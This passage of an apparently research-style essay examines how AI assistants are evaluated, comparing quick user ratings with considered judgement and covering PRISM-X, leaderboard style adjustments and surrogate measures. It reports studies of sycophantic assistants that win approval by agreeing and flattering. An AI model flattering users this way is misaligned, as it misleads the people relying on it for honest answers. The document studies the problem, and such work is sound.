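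This argument is a useful check on researchers who dislike flattery themselves. But a thumbs-up isn't evidence for or against it, because a user who is glad to defer and one who wishes she could stop will both give one, just as Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts both take the drug. In KIOS's *AI's a suck up*, the computer scientist Ishtiaque Ahmed says that people are getting addicted to AI because it keeps validating them. He may be right, but one eight-round conversation isn't enough to show that either.

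It also matters whether people want comfort or a favourable verdict, since an assistant can provide one without the other. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers on the *Science* paper, suggested to AP that an assistant might validate how the user feels and also ask what the other person might be feeling. In the live experiment, both versions of the assistant had instructions to be empathic, and people still rated the agreeing one higher. So they probably wanted the favourable verdict too, or at least disliked hearing that they were wrong. The experiment had no version that offered sympathy without taking a side, which might have done as well as either.

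On the present evidence, distrust of ratings seems better founded when the user asks who was right, because she is then relying on the answer to be informative. The case for distrust is much weaker when she asks for sympathy or for help wording a message. Evaluators who score answers for sycophancy, as PRISM-X did, should therefore check what the user asked for before treating a high sycophancy score as a fault.

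### A test that could separate the two

At the end of the live experiment, the researchers told all participants that the model's opinion had been assigned in advance and wasn't a real judgement of the conflict. They could have gathered better evidence by asking for the ratings again at that point.

Suppose the agreeing version averaged 5.5 for quality before this explanation and the disapproving one 5.0. Both scores would probably fall once people knew the opinion was fixed. If both fell to 4.0, the original gap would have depended on people taking the verdict seriously, and an evaluator should not count it in the agreeing version's favour. If they fell to 4.5 and 4.0, people would still prefer agreement they knew to be empty, which would support the view that they want validation for its own sake. Participants might lower their ratings to avoid looking gullible, but both groups would face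 that pressure, since both had listened to a model with a fixed opinion.

The researchers could run a second round some weeks later, when people have the benefit of hindsight. They could ask whether people had apologised, how the other person had responded, and which kind of answer they would want the next time they were angry with someone. People asked in a calm moment can also consider whether they endorse their wish to be told they are right. Some will prefer the agreeing assistant both times. Others will have liked it at the time but now wish they had had the other one, and an evaluator can't learn how many such people there are from ratings taken straight after the conversation.

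## When the choice of measure changes which system wins

A person can like one answer at first and prefer another on reflection, yet immediate ratings and considered judgement may still rank AI systems in the same order. Whether the rankings match depends on how the systems differ and how much those differences affect each measure.

### A reversal in an invented example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an evaluator scores two systems from 0 to 10 on substance (how correct and useful their answers are) and on pleasantness (how warm, polished and agreeable they are). System A gets 5 for substance and 9 for pleasantness, while System B gets 8 for substance and 5 for pleasantness. Suppose also that the weights are 0.4 for substance and 0.6 for pleasantness in immediate approval, and 0.9 and 0.1 in considered judgement.

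| Measure | System A | System B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate approval | 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.4 | 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.2 | A |
| Considered judgement | 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 9 = 5.4 | 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7 | B |

If *s* is the weight on substance and *p* the weight on pleasantness, A wins when

5*s* + 9*p* > 8*s* + 5*p*

which simplifies to *p* > ¾*s*. A therefore wins only if the weight on pleasantness exceeds three-quarters of the weight on substance. Under immediate approval *p* is 1.5 times *s*, and under considered judgement it is about a ninth of *s*, so the two measures fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Different weights don't always produce a reversal. If considered judgement used 0.55 and 0.45, it would care noticeably less about pleasantness than immediate approval does, but A would still win, by 6.8 to 6.65.

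The threshold is B's lead on substance divided by A's lead on pleasantness, here 3/4. If B's developer improved its pleasantness score from 5 to 7, the threshold would rise to 3/2 and the two systems would tie on immediate approval at 7.4. Any further improvement would put B ahead on both measures, even while A was still the more pleasant system.

A system that is better on both qualities wins whatever the weights, as long as neither weight is negative. A weight could be negative for someone who, on reflection, objects to being flattered and so might count some of A's pleasantness against it.

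Reversals are therefore most likely between systems that trade one quality for another, such as an assistant and a version of it tuned for warmth. They are less likely between a new model and a much weaker old one. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, two chatbots with nearly equal immediate ratings received hindsight ratings more than a point apart.

### Selecting from many candidates

Developers often choose among more than two versions. Suppose a developer measures immediate approval for ten candidates and releases the one with the highest score. To work out how that version scores on considered judgement, we can standardise both measures to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assume that they are normally distributed with correlation *c*.

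A candidate's considered score is then *c* times its immediate score, plus a remainder that averages zero and is unrelated to the immediate score. The highest of ten independent immediate scores averages about 1.54. The remainder still averages zero when the winner is chosen by immediate score, so the winner's expected considered score is about 1.54*c*.

| Correlation *c* | Chance that the measures rank two random systems in opposite orders | Expected considered score, best of 10 | Expected considered score, best of 100 |
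|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40% | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.77 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 1.23 | 2.01 |
| 1 | 0% | 1.54 | 2.51 |

A candidate picked at random would average 0, so choosing by immediate approval helps whenever *c* is positive. But at *c* = 0.3 the developer gets 0.46, whereas choosing by considered judgement would give 1.54. Improving the measure can also help more than testing more candidates. Testing 10 candidates with a correlation of 0.5 gives a slightly better result than testing 100 with a correlation of 0.3.

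The winner's immediate score becomes more misleading as the number of candidates grows. At *c* = 0.3, increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 100 raises the winner's average immediate score from 1.54 to 2.51, but its average considered score only from 0.46 to 0.75.

The calculation assumes that the relationship between the two scores is the same at the top as in the middle, which may be too optimistic. When Meta trained an assistant hard on heart reactions, it received more hearts but its helpfulness score fell. There is also no good estimate of *c* for real assistants. Getting one would require considered judgements of many systems, and Liang and colleagues' experiment with people compared only two.

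### The PRISM-X experiment

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, compared four systems on several measures at once. They invited back the PRISM participants, and 530 took part about two years later. The researchers used the old ratings to build three of the four systems:

- The **generic** model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with no further training.
- The **pooled** model was the same model after preference fine-tuning on everyone's PRISM ratings.
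- The **individual** model had similar fine-tuning but also learned a short numerical code for each participant, so it could answer each person differently.
- The **prompted** model had no extra training. It received a written description of the participant, either basic demographics or a fuller profile that GPT-4o had written from their PRISM data. Some participants got an 8B version and others a 70B version.

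Each person completed four rounds: one on any subject, one on something important to them, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing. They wrote an opening message, saw answers from all four models without knowing which was which, and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

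Finally, participants said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model, up to $10. The researchers used a procedure in which a person names a maximum price, a random price is drawn, and the person buys only if the random price is no higher than that maximum. This gives people a reason to be honest, because naming a false maximum can't get them a better deal, but in this case the purchase was hypothetical.

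The researchers also recorded which model each person spoke to first after seeing the opening answers, and how much they wrote to each one.

| Measure | Individual | Pooled | Generic | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite opening answer | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Odds of first place in the ranking, relative to generic | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Rating, relative to generic | +5.78 | +4.33 | 0 | −3.61 |
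| Weekly payment, relative to generic | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | $0 | −$0.22 |
| Odds that the user spoke to it first, relative to generic | 1.14 | No clear difference | 1 | No clear difference |
| How much the user wrote, relative to generic | More | No clear difference | – | No clear difference |

The models came in the same order on all four explicit measures, but the gaps were modest. Kirk and colleagues estimated from the full rankings that people would place the individual model above the generic one 59% of the time, and above the pooled one only 51% of the time.

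The evidence that the individual model beat the pooled one was stronger on some measures than on others. After correction for multiple tests, the difference was significant for ratings (1.46 points), just short of significance for first choices and payment, and far from significant for first place in the ranking. The measures may still have captured the same preferences, because a slider can register a small difference that a choice of one favourite misses.

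### Agreement between the measures

The same person often favoured different models on different measures, which the averages don't show. Ratings and payment gave the same top model in 72.3% of cases, the highest agreement between any two measures. When the researchers converted each person's ratings into a ranking, its top model matched the one in the ranking that person had just given 68.8% of the time. Tied ratings may explain some of the mismatches, but people evidently don't always name the same favourite when asked in two ways within a few minutes. Much of this inconsistency averages out over more than 2,000 rounds.

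Explicit and behavioural measures agreed on the top model only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks from four models. But behaviour was a poor guide to preference for reasons specific to the experiment. Participants were told to talk to every model enough to form an opinion, and someone may write more to a model because it has misunderstood them. The low agreement is a reason not to treat message length as a sign of approval, but it is little evidence of whether people would return to the model they rated highest.

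The agreement among the explicit measures is also limited evidence of what people want. The same people answered all the questions about the same conversations, in a session that took 52 minutes on average. If a longer answer or a flattering remark influenced their choice, it could also have influenced the ranking, the rating and the payment. Nobody had acted on the advice, checked it or gone through a reflection exercise before judging it, so PRISM-X can't show whether considered judgement would have ranked the systems in the same order.

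Kirk and colleagues could have obtained a more reflective measure by asking participants to judge the conversations against their own statements of how they wanted an AI model to behave. Participants had written these statements in 2023, and when they reread them in 2025, 92% agreed that the statements still applied. Such judgements would still have fallen short of reflective endorsement, but they would have shown whether the models people liked also behaved as they had asked.

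Technical faults can affect preference scores. Errors interrupted 6.7% of conversations, and a model that failed to give its first answer lost about 56 rating points. The pooled model had more of these failures than the others. Its lead over the generic model was 2.26 points before the researchers adjusted for errors and 4.33 points after.

### Length and sycophancy

The fine-tuned models wrote longer answers. Their first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose the answer.

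If length has the same effect for every model, a rough calculation suggests that the 49 extra characters would raise the odds of choosing a fine-tuned model by about 25%. The observed increases over the generic model were 46% for the individual model and 31% for the pooled one. The prompted model's shorter answers would lower its odds by about 18%, close to the observed 20%. When Kirk and colleagues held length constant, the gaps between the models shrank considerably, though the individual model kept a significant lead over the generic one in first choices, rankings and ratings.

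The researchers also had a language model, GPT-5.4, score the answers from 1 to 10 on sycophancy, relationship-seeking (acting like a friend instead of a tool), specificity and opinionatedness. Its scores were consistent when it repeated the task, but this doesn't show that they measured the traits accurately. The fine-tuned models scored higher than the other two on sycophancy, relationship-seeking and specificity. Among answers of the same length, people gave higher ratings to those with more of each of these three traits.

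| Trait | Fine-tuned models' extra score | Rating points per point of the trait | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The fine-tuned models averaged about 6.9 rating points more than the other two. On these figures, sycophancy would account for roughly 1.1 points, so if people ignored it in their considered judgements, the fine-tuned models would still be well ahead. To put them behind, people would have to deduct more than 11 rating points for each point of sycophancy, if everything else stayed the same. This calculation is only a guide because it treats correlations as effects. It also leaves out what worries Kirk and colleagues most, that people who use such models for months or years could become dependent on them or come to expect less disagreement. That might change the verdict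 on a model by much more than a few points, but a single session can't show it.

### Simulated raters

Asking people for considered judgements is expensive, so an evaluator might have a language model imitate those judgements instead. PRISM-X tested this kind of imitation for immediate judgements. GPT-4o played each participant, using their demographics and their descriptions of themselves and of the AI behaviour they wanted. In one condition, it ranked the participant's actual conversations. In the other, it held its own conversations with the four models and ranked those.

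Averaged over all participants, both sets of rankings closely matched the human ones, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. But there were only four models, and GPT-4o reversed the order of the top two when it ranked the real conversations. It was much worse at predicting individuals' preferences, identifying the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time from the real conversations and 32.3% from its own. People's ratings and rankings matched 68.8% of the time.

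The order in which models were listed also had a large influence on GPT-4o's rankings. When it ranked its own conversations, it put the model listed first at the top 44.9% of the time and the one listed last at the top 7.2% of the time. Human participants chose the model in each position 23% to 29% of the time. The simulated users were also more polite and flattering than real ones, and avoided subjects that real users had raised, such as abortion and Israel–Palestine.

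Kirk and colleagues point out that better simulators exist, but any simulator that imitates immediate judgements would tend to miss the same reversals. In the invented example, a simulator that perfectly imitated people's first reactions would choose A.

### How leaderboards adjust for length and style

The operators of chat leaderboards know that presentation affects votes, and several now adjust for it. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, August 2024), a blog post from the research group that started the Arena, presented an early version of this adjustment. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the adjusted ranking has been the default view of the Arena's leaderboard since May 2025.

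Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the method. They add style to the Bradley-Terry model, in which the odds that people prefer A to B are *a*/*b*. With length included, the formula becomes

odds = (*a*/*b*) × e^(γ*d*)

where *d* is the difference between the lengths of the two answers divided by their sum, and γ is the effect of length on votes. Dividing by the sum makes *d* depend on relative length. A gap of 20 tokens gives a *d* of 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. The Arena adds similar terms for headings, lists and bold text.

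The program estimates γ and the strengths together from the same votes. It can separate them because a system's answers vary in length. If A does better on requests where its answer is unusually long, the fit attributes some of its success to length. Suppose A's answers are always 300 tokens long and B's are always 100, so that *d* is 0.5, and γ is estimated from other contests to be 2.2. Length alone would then triple A's odds of winning. If A wins 75% of the votes, which is odds of 3 to 1, the adjusted model gives the two systems equal strength.

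In 2024 the adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially. Li and colleagues found that length had by far the largest effect. Arena's later extension, *Sentiment Control*, also adjusted for emoji and emotional tone. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick then fell, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

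Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) adjusts its rankings for loading time, among other features, because users tended to prefer slower answers, perhaps taking the delay as a sign of careful thought. After all the adjustments, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) reports a larger change on Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government. On the live site on 27 July 2026, switching on the adjustment for length and formatting moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. In the paper's analysis of about 137,000 French-language votes from an earlier release of the site's data, GPT-5.3 rose 18 places with an adjustment for formatting alone, and 43 with one that also covered length, vocabulary and sentence structure. The fuller adjustment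 moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

Zilinskas and colleagues warn against treating the expectation that GPT-5.3 would lead as independent evidence for the adjusted ranking. They compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of ability. The comparison gives no sign that adjustment brought the ranking closer to ability. Across the 38 models with scores on both, the correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjustment for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. These differences could be due to chance, and the 38 models included neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium.

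### Why an adjusted vote is still an immediate one

The adjustment changes how a vote is analysed, but not the voter's time, information or reflection procedure. If two answers have the same length and formatting and one contains an invented court ruling, the adjustment doesn't help the voter find it. An answer can earn votes because its content looks correct when it isn't, as Wen and colleagues' faulty programs did, and removing the effect of bold text won't reveal the error.

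The adjustment also covers only measured cues. The Arena's ranking changed again when tone was added, and could change further if agreement with the user or assertiveness were included. Both are harder to count than headings, and neither is always a fault.

Removing a cue completely can also overcorrect. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may go with quality, for example when a longer answer works through a difficult problem step by step. Suppose system C scores 7 for substance and 9 for pleasantness, and system D scores 7.2 and 5. With the earlier weights, C wins on immediate approval (8.2 to 5.9) and on considered judgement (7.2 to 7.0). If an analyst removes pleasantness altogether, D wins 7.2 to 7. This reversal conflicts with considered judgement, in which people still gave pleasantness some weight.

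The size of a cue's effect also varies with the voters and the systems. Huang and colleagues ran two rounds of voting on models that AI agents had trained. A standard increase in relative length raised the odds of winning by about 18% in the first round and about 48% in the second, though the first estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. The Arena's 2024 figure corresponds to about 28%. In the first round, a reference model from the chipmaker NVIDIA led the best agent-trained model by 1,182 points to 1,161 in the raw ratings, but only by 1,095 to 1,094 after adjustment. An evaluator could fairly report that much of the lead was associated with presentation. The voters were never asked whether they would stand by their preference for the longer or better-formatted answers.

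A result from the second round shows how hard it is to separate length from value. After adjustment for style, the model that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had trained went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's model to 35 behind, while its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. The adjustment may have removed too little of the effect of length. But 61 tokens is only a few sentences, so the extra length may have been useful, as it may have been in PRISM's 50-word answers. To find out, Huang and colleagues would have to give voters the facts, or ask them again after they had used the answers.

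## Combining quick and considered judgements in one evaluation

An evaluator can estimate the average considered judgement without getting one from every rater. She can collect quick ratings from everybody, ask a random few of them again for a considered judgement, and use the change in their answers to correct the overall average. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) describes this method, called prediction-powered inference, as combining a small set of real measurements with a much larger set of machine-learning predictions. Quick ratings can take the place of the predictions.

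### Correcting a large sample with a small one

Suppose 10,000 users give a system's answers a thumbs-up (counted as 1) or a thumbs-down (0) as soon as they read them, and the average is 0.72. The evaluator picks 200 of these users at random and asks them again a month later. In this audit, the quick ratings average 0.74 and the considered ones 0.61. The corrected estimate is

average quick rating + average change in the audit = 0.72 + (0.61 − 0.74) = 0.59

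The audit alone would have given 0.61. The corrected figure is lower because the 200 people happened to be slightly easier to please than the full 10,000.

The uncertainty comes from both samples:

standard error ≈ √(*σ*q²/10,000 + *σ*d²/200)

Here *σ*q is the standard deviation of the quick ratings, about 0.45, and *σ*d is the standard deviation of the changes in the audit. If 34 people changed from approval to disapproval and 8 changed the other way, *σ*d is about 0.44. The standard error is then 0.031, and the 95% confidence interval is 0.53 to 0.65. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the audit, so another million quick ratings would barely reduce it. Doubling the audit to 400 people would reduce the standard error to 0.022.

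Quick ratings can also make the estimate worse. If they were unrelated to the considered ones, using them this way would give a standard error of 0.047, compared with 0.034 for the audit alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore add a weight, calculated from the data. A weight of 1 gives the estimate above, and a weight of 0 ignores the quick ratings. In this example the best weight is about 0.6, which lowers the standard error to 0.029. The 200 considered judgements are then as informative as about 286 would be without quick ratings, a useful but modest gain.

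### When a quick rating can replace a later one

It would be cheaper still to skip the audit and predict considered judgements from quick ones. Medical researchers do something similar when they judge a cancer drug by the size of the tumour, because survival takes years to observe. In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice set a strict condition for such a substitute, or surrogate. Once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient had must not help us predict the final outcome. For two AI systems, the condition is

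P(later approval | quick rating, system) = P(later approval | quick rating)

In other words, among people who gave the same quick rating, the same share must approve later whichever system they used. A system that raises ratings directly, by pleasing the rater, breaks this condition. Suppose a developer adds praise to an assistant's answers and leaves the advice unchanged. A third of the people who would previously have approved only later now approve at first, as do a third of those who would never have approved.

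| | Plain version | Version with praise |
|---|---|---|
| Approve at once | 60% | 73.3% |
| Of those, still approve later | 80% | 70.9% |
| Of the rest, approve later | 30% | 30% |
| Approve later overall | 60% | 60% |

With the plain version, 80% of users who approve early also approve later, as do 30% of the others. An evaluator who applied these rates to the version with praise would predict 66.7% later approval, but the true figure is still 60%. If some users came to resent the praise, later approval would fall while the prediction rose.

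Prentice's condition therefore has to hold for the particular systems under comparison. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events*, a paper on trials of cholesterol-lowering drugs, makes the same point about medicine, where a marker may meet the criteria for one treatment but not for another.

Using several early measures can help predict a later outcome. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) fit a formula to past data that include both the early measures and the final outcome. They then use the formula to predict the outcome for people in a new experiment and compare the average prediction for each group. An evaluator of assistants could predict considered approval from the quick rating, whether the user came back and whether she had to rephrase her question.

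Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, which raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. Using only the first six quarters of Riverside data and a formula fitted in three other Californian locations, they estimated the nine-year effect at 6.1 points. The average effect in those six quarters was 11.7 points, so assuming that it would last would have given a far too high estimate. With only one quarter of data, the index gave an estimate of 1.1 points.

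The method requires Prentice's condition to hold for the early measures taken together, and the link between those measures and the outcome must be the same in the old and new data. Athey and colleagues give the example of predicting purchases from clicks, based on data from informative advertisements. The prediction fails for a clickbait advertisement because people with no interest in the product click on it. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would probably reduce the error.

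More measures won't necessarily solve the problem, because some people are enthusiastic about everything and give high ratings both immediately and later. This makes raising quick ratings seem to increase later approval more than it does. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring such common causes leads to overestimates. In the worst case, short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

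### How often early results mislead

Online platforms have the most experience with this problem, and much of it is reassuring. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that changes rarely have opposite effects in the short and long run. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

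However, these comparisons mostly set early behaviour against later behaviour, such as daily use, so they are weak evidence of whether users would approve on reflection. The participants also named exceptions, including changes to the quality of content. Facebook switched off some penalties for low-quality content, including clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy", watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was above the comparison group's. Flattery may well be another exception, since it also makes an answer more appealing without making it more useful.

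Sigerson and colleagues add that a surrogate generally works only for the kind of experiment that produced it, and that people can game it. If engagement on day 7 has predicted engagement on day 60, a team can send everyone a notification on day 7 so that it no longer does. Training an assistant on quick ratings could similarly stop quick approval from predicting considered approval.

### Why each system needs its own correction

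Suppose system A's quick ratings average 0.72 and system B's 0.66, and separate audits of the two systems give average changes of −0.20 for A and −0.05 for B. The corrected scores are 0.52 and 0.61, so B ranks higher. If the evaluator had pooled the audits and subtracted 0.125 from both scores, A would have stayed ahead, because subtracting the same amount from every system can't change their order.

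Correcting each system separately requires more follow-ups. With 200 per system and the same spread of changes as before, the standard error of the gap between A and B is about 0.044, so a gap of 0.09 is only about two standard errors. A gap of 0.05 would need about 660 follow-ups per system to reach two standard errors.

An evaluator can use the audits to check whether a shared correction would have been safe. She predicts considered judgements from quick ratings, then checks whether adding the system's name improves the prediction. If it does, Prentice's condition fails, but if it doesn't, the condition may still fail because the audit may be too small to show it. In the example with praise, the gap between 80% and 70.9% would be less than two standard errors with 200 people per version, so she could easily miss it. She should also repeat the audit after a major update, because a correction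 for the old version may not fit the new one.

### Designing the follow-up

To decide whom to ask again, the evaluator should first pick conversations at random, before anyone knows how they turned out. If she picks users at random instead, someone with one conversation counts as much as someone with a hundred, so the average describes users rather than conversations. She can include extra conversations about health or relationships, where considered judgements are more likely to differ, as long as she gives each conversation on those topics less weight in the overall average.

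The right delay before a follow-up measurement depends on how long the consequences take to appear. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), a trial of a support chatbot, measured distress after seven days and again after a month. At a month, distress had fallen by 9.84 points in the chatbot group and 7.26 in the control group, a smaller difference than at seven days. Without a control group, an evaluator might have credited the chatbot with the whole 9.84 points, including recovery that would have happened anyway.

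Some effects appear only with repeated use. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. After each session, users of the sycophantic version felt more understood than users of the neutral one and found the conversation more helpful. But over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people.

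The neutral version makes this comparison more informative than one between agreement and disapproval. But the difference is small, the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory, and they deliberately chose topics involving actions that might be unwise. Satisfaction with friends is also an outcome rather than users' judgement of the chatbot. An evaluator would have to ask users whether they accept slightly less satisfying conversations with friends in exchange for the chatbot's support, as some might.

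Evaluators who can't wait for outcomes sometimes ask raters to predict them. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters ranked the same replies twice, once for which was best overall and once for their longer-term impact if the person followed the advice for several months. This takes little extra effort and makes raters think about consequences, but they are still guessing about someone they don't know.

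People should get the same kinds of information at the second rating for every system. At a minimum, they need to see the original exchange again, because they may remember only how it ended. If they also see a checker's findings, the checker shouldn't know which system wrote the answer. Asking people why their rating changed also helps, once they have given the second rating. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of a tool that warns chatbot users about risks, told participants whether their trust in chatbots had risen or fallen between two surveys, then asked whether the second rating reflected the chatbot itself, the experience of using it with the tool, or both.

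Before collecting any data, the evaluator should fix the reflection procedure in writing, including the questions, their order and the time allowed. Otherwise she could try several procedures and report only the one that favours her preferred system.

### Missing answers, privacy and cost

Random selection keeps the estimate unbiased only if the people selected reply. Suppose the evaluator in the first example had to invite 400 people to get her 200 answers. Among those who replied, approval fell by 0.13. If it fell by 0.33 among those who didn't, the average change is −0.23 and the true score is 0.49, not 0.59. The standard error of 0.031 does not account for this bias.

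Dropout is a bigger problem in long follow-ups. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of Character.AI users, 439 of 1,182 people (37%) answered a second survey about a year after the first. The researchers used a Heckman correction, which models who returns together with the outcome. This can reduce the bias from dropout, but it relies on assumptions about why people left. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week study and paid a $10 bonus for finishing. In that study, 84.3% of chatbot users completed all 12 sessions, and dropout didn't differ significantly between the three chatbots. The researchers still assumed that, among people with the same recorded answers, dropping out didn't depend on the missing ones.

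An evaluator can test that assumption by picking a random sample of the people who didn't reply and trying much harder to reach them, for example by phoning or offering more money. If their views have changed more than everyone else's, she can adjust the estimate.

Following up with people also requires keeping their contact details and linking them to conversations that may be about illness, debt or a marriage. The evaluator should ask for consent at the start, and could leave the transcript on the user's device and collect only the two ratings. Some people will refuse, perhaps those with the most sensitive conversations, so better privacy protection can also make the sample more representative.

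The cost of a follow-up determines whether quick ratings are worth buying. In the first example, 10,000 quick ratings were as useful as about 86 extra follow-ups. At 20 pence each, roughly what PRISM paid its participants, the ratings would cost £2,000, so buying them would make sense only if a follow-up cost more than about £23. A company that already collects thumbs-up ratings doesn't need to buy them and should spend its money on follow-ups.

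### Matching the measure to the purpose

For the tone of a joke, the user's immediate approval is nearly all an evaluation needs to measure. A joke that makes her laugh has succeeded, and asking her about it a month later would mostly test her memory. The exception is a joke meant for someone else, such as a line in a wedding speech, which she should rate after the wedding.

A coding fix can look right and still be wrong, as happened with the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Whoever runs the evaluation should therefore run a full set of tests and show the user the results before asking which fix she prefers. Asking her again two weeks later would catch faults that the tests missed and show whether she could still understand the code when she had to change it.

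Hindsight is less reliable for medical advice because many minor complaints clear up whatever the advice, and a sound treatment can fail. Clinicians should establish whether each answer is correct and safe, and patients can then choose between the acceptable answers based on tone and detail. A preference audit is also likely to miss rare dangers, so safety should be tested separately. If one answer in 1,000 causes serious harm, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no such case.

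Companion chatbots need the longest follow-up because people use them for months and may change over that time. Heavy use could mean that a person values the chatbot or that something is wrong. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues in which people who chose to use a chatbot more had worse outcomes. The researchers did not randomly assign how much people used it, so lonelier people may have used it more.

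Evidence from people who stop using AI is more informative. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) compared people who gave up AI for a period with a control group, and found that the first group was still less lonely two weeks after the break. That result concerns AI use in general, but an evaluator could offer users of a companion chatbot a similar break and ask them afterwards, away from the chatbot, whether they want to go back and why. Their answers would be closer to reflective endorsement than a rating given at the end of a comforting conversation.

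### One score or several

A developer who must choose one of ten candidate systems to release can use a single score to rank them. Technology companies often use a single metric, called an overall evaluation criterion, to decide whether a change has succeeded. Choosing the score in advance also makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards. If two equally good systems were compared on five unrelated measures, there would be a 94% chance that each would lead on at least one, which would let both developers claim that their system was better.

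The case for reporting several measures is that the weights in a single score are judgements about what matters, and readers may disagree with them. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* argues that no single score can settle every question about a user's interests. Separate measures also help a developer find the cause of a problem, since different problems could produce the same average score. High immediate approval and low hindsight approval suggest misleading or flattering answers, while low scores on both suggest answers that are simply bad.

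The evaluator can publish each measure with its margin of error and show how the overall winner depends on the weights. In the earlier comparison, A leads by 0.06 on quick approval and B leads by 0.09 on corrected approval, so A wins a weighted average only if quick approval gets more than 60% of the weight. Someone choosing an assistant to write jokes might accept that weight, but someone choosing one to advise on a divorce probably wouldn't. Serious harm should stay out of the average, because a pleasant tone can't make up for dangerous advice.
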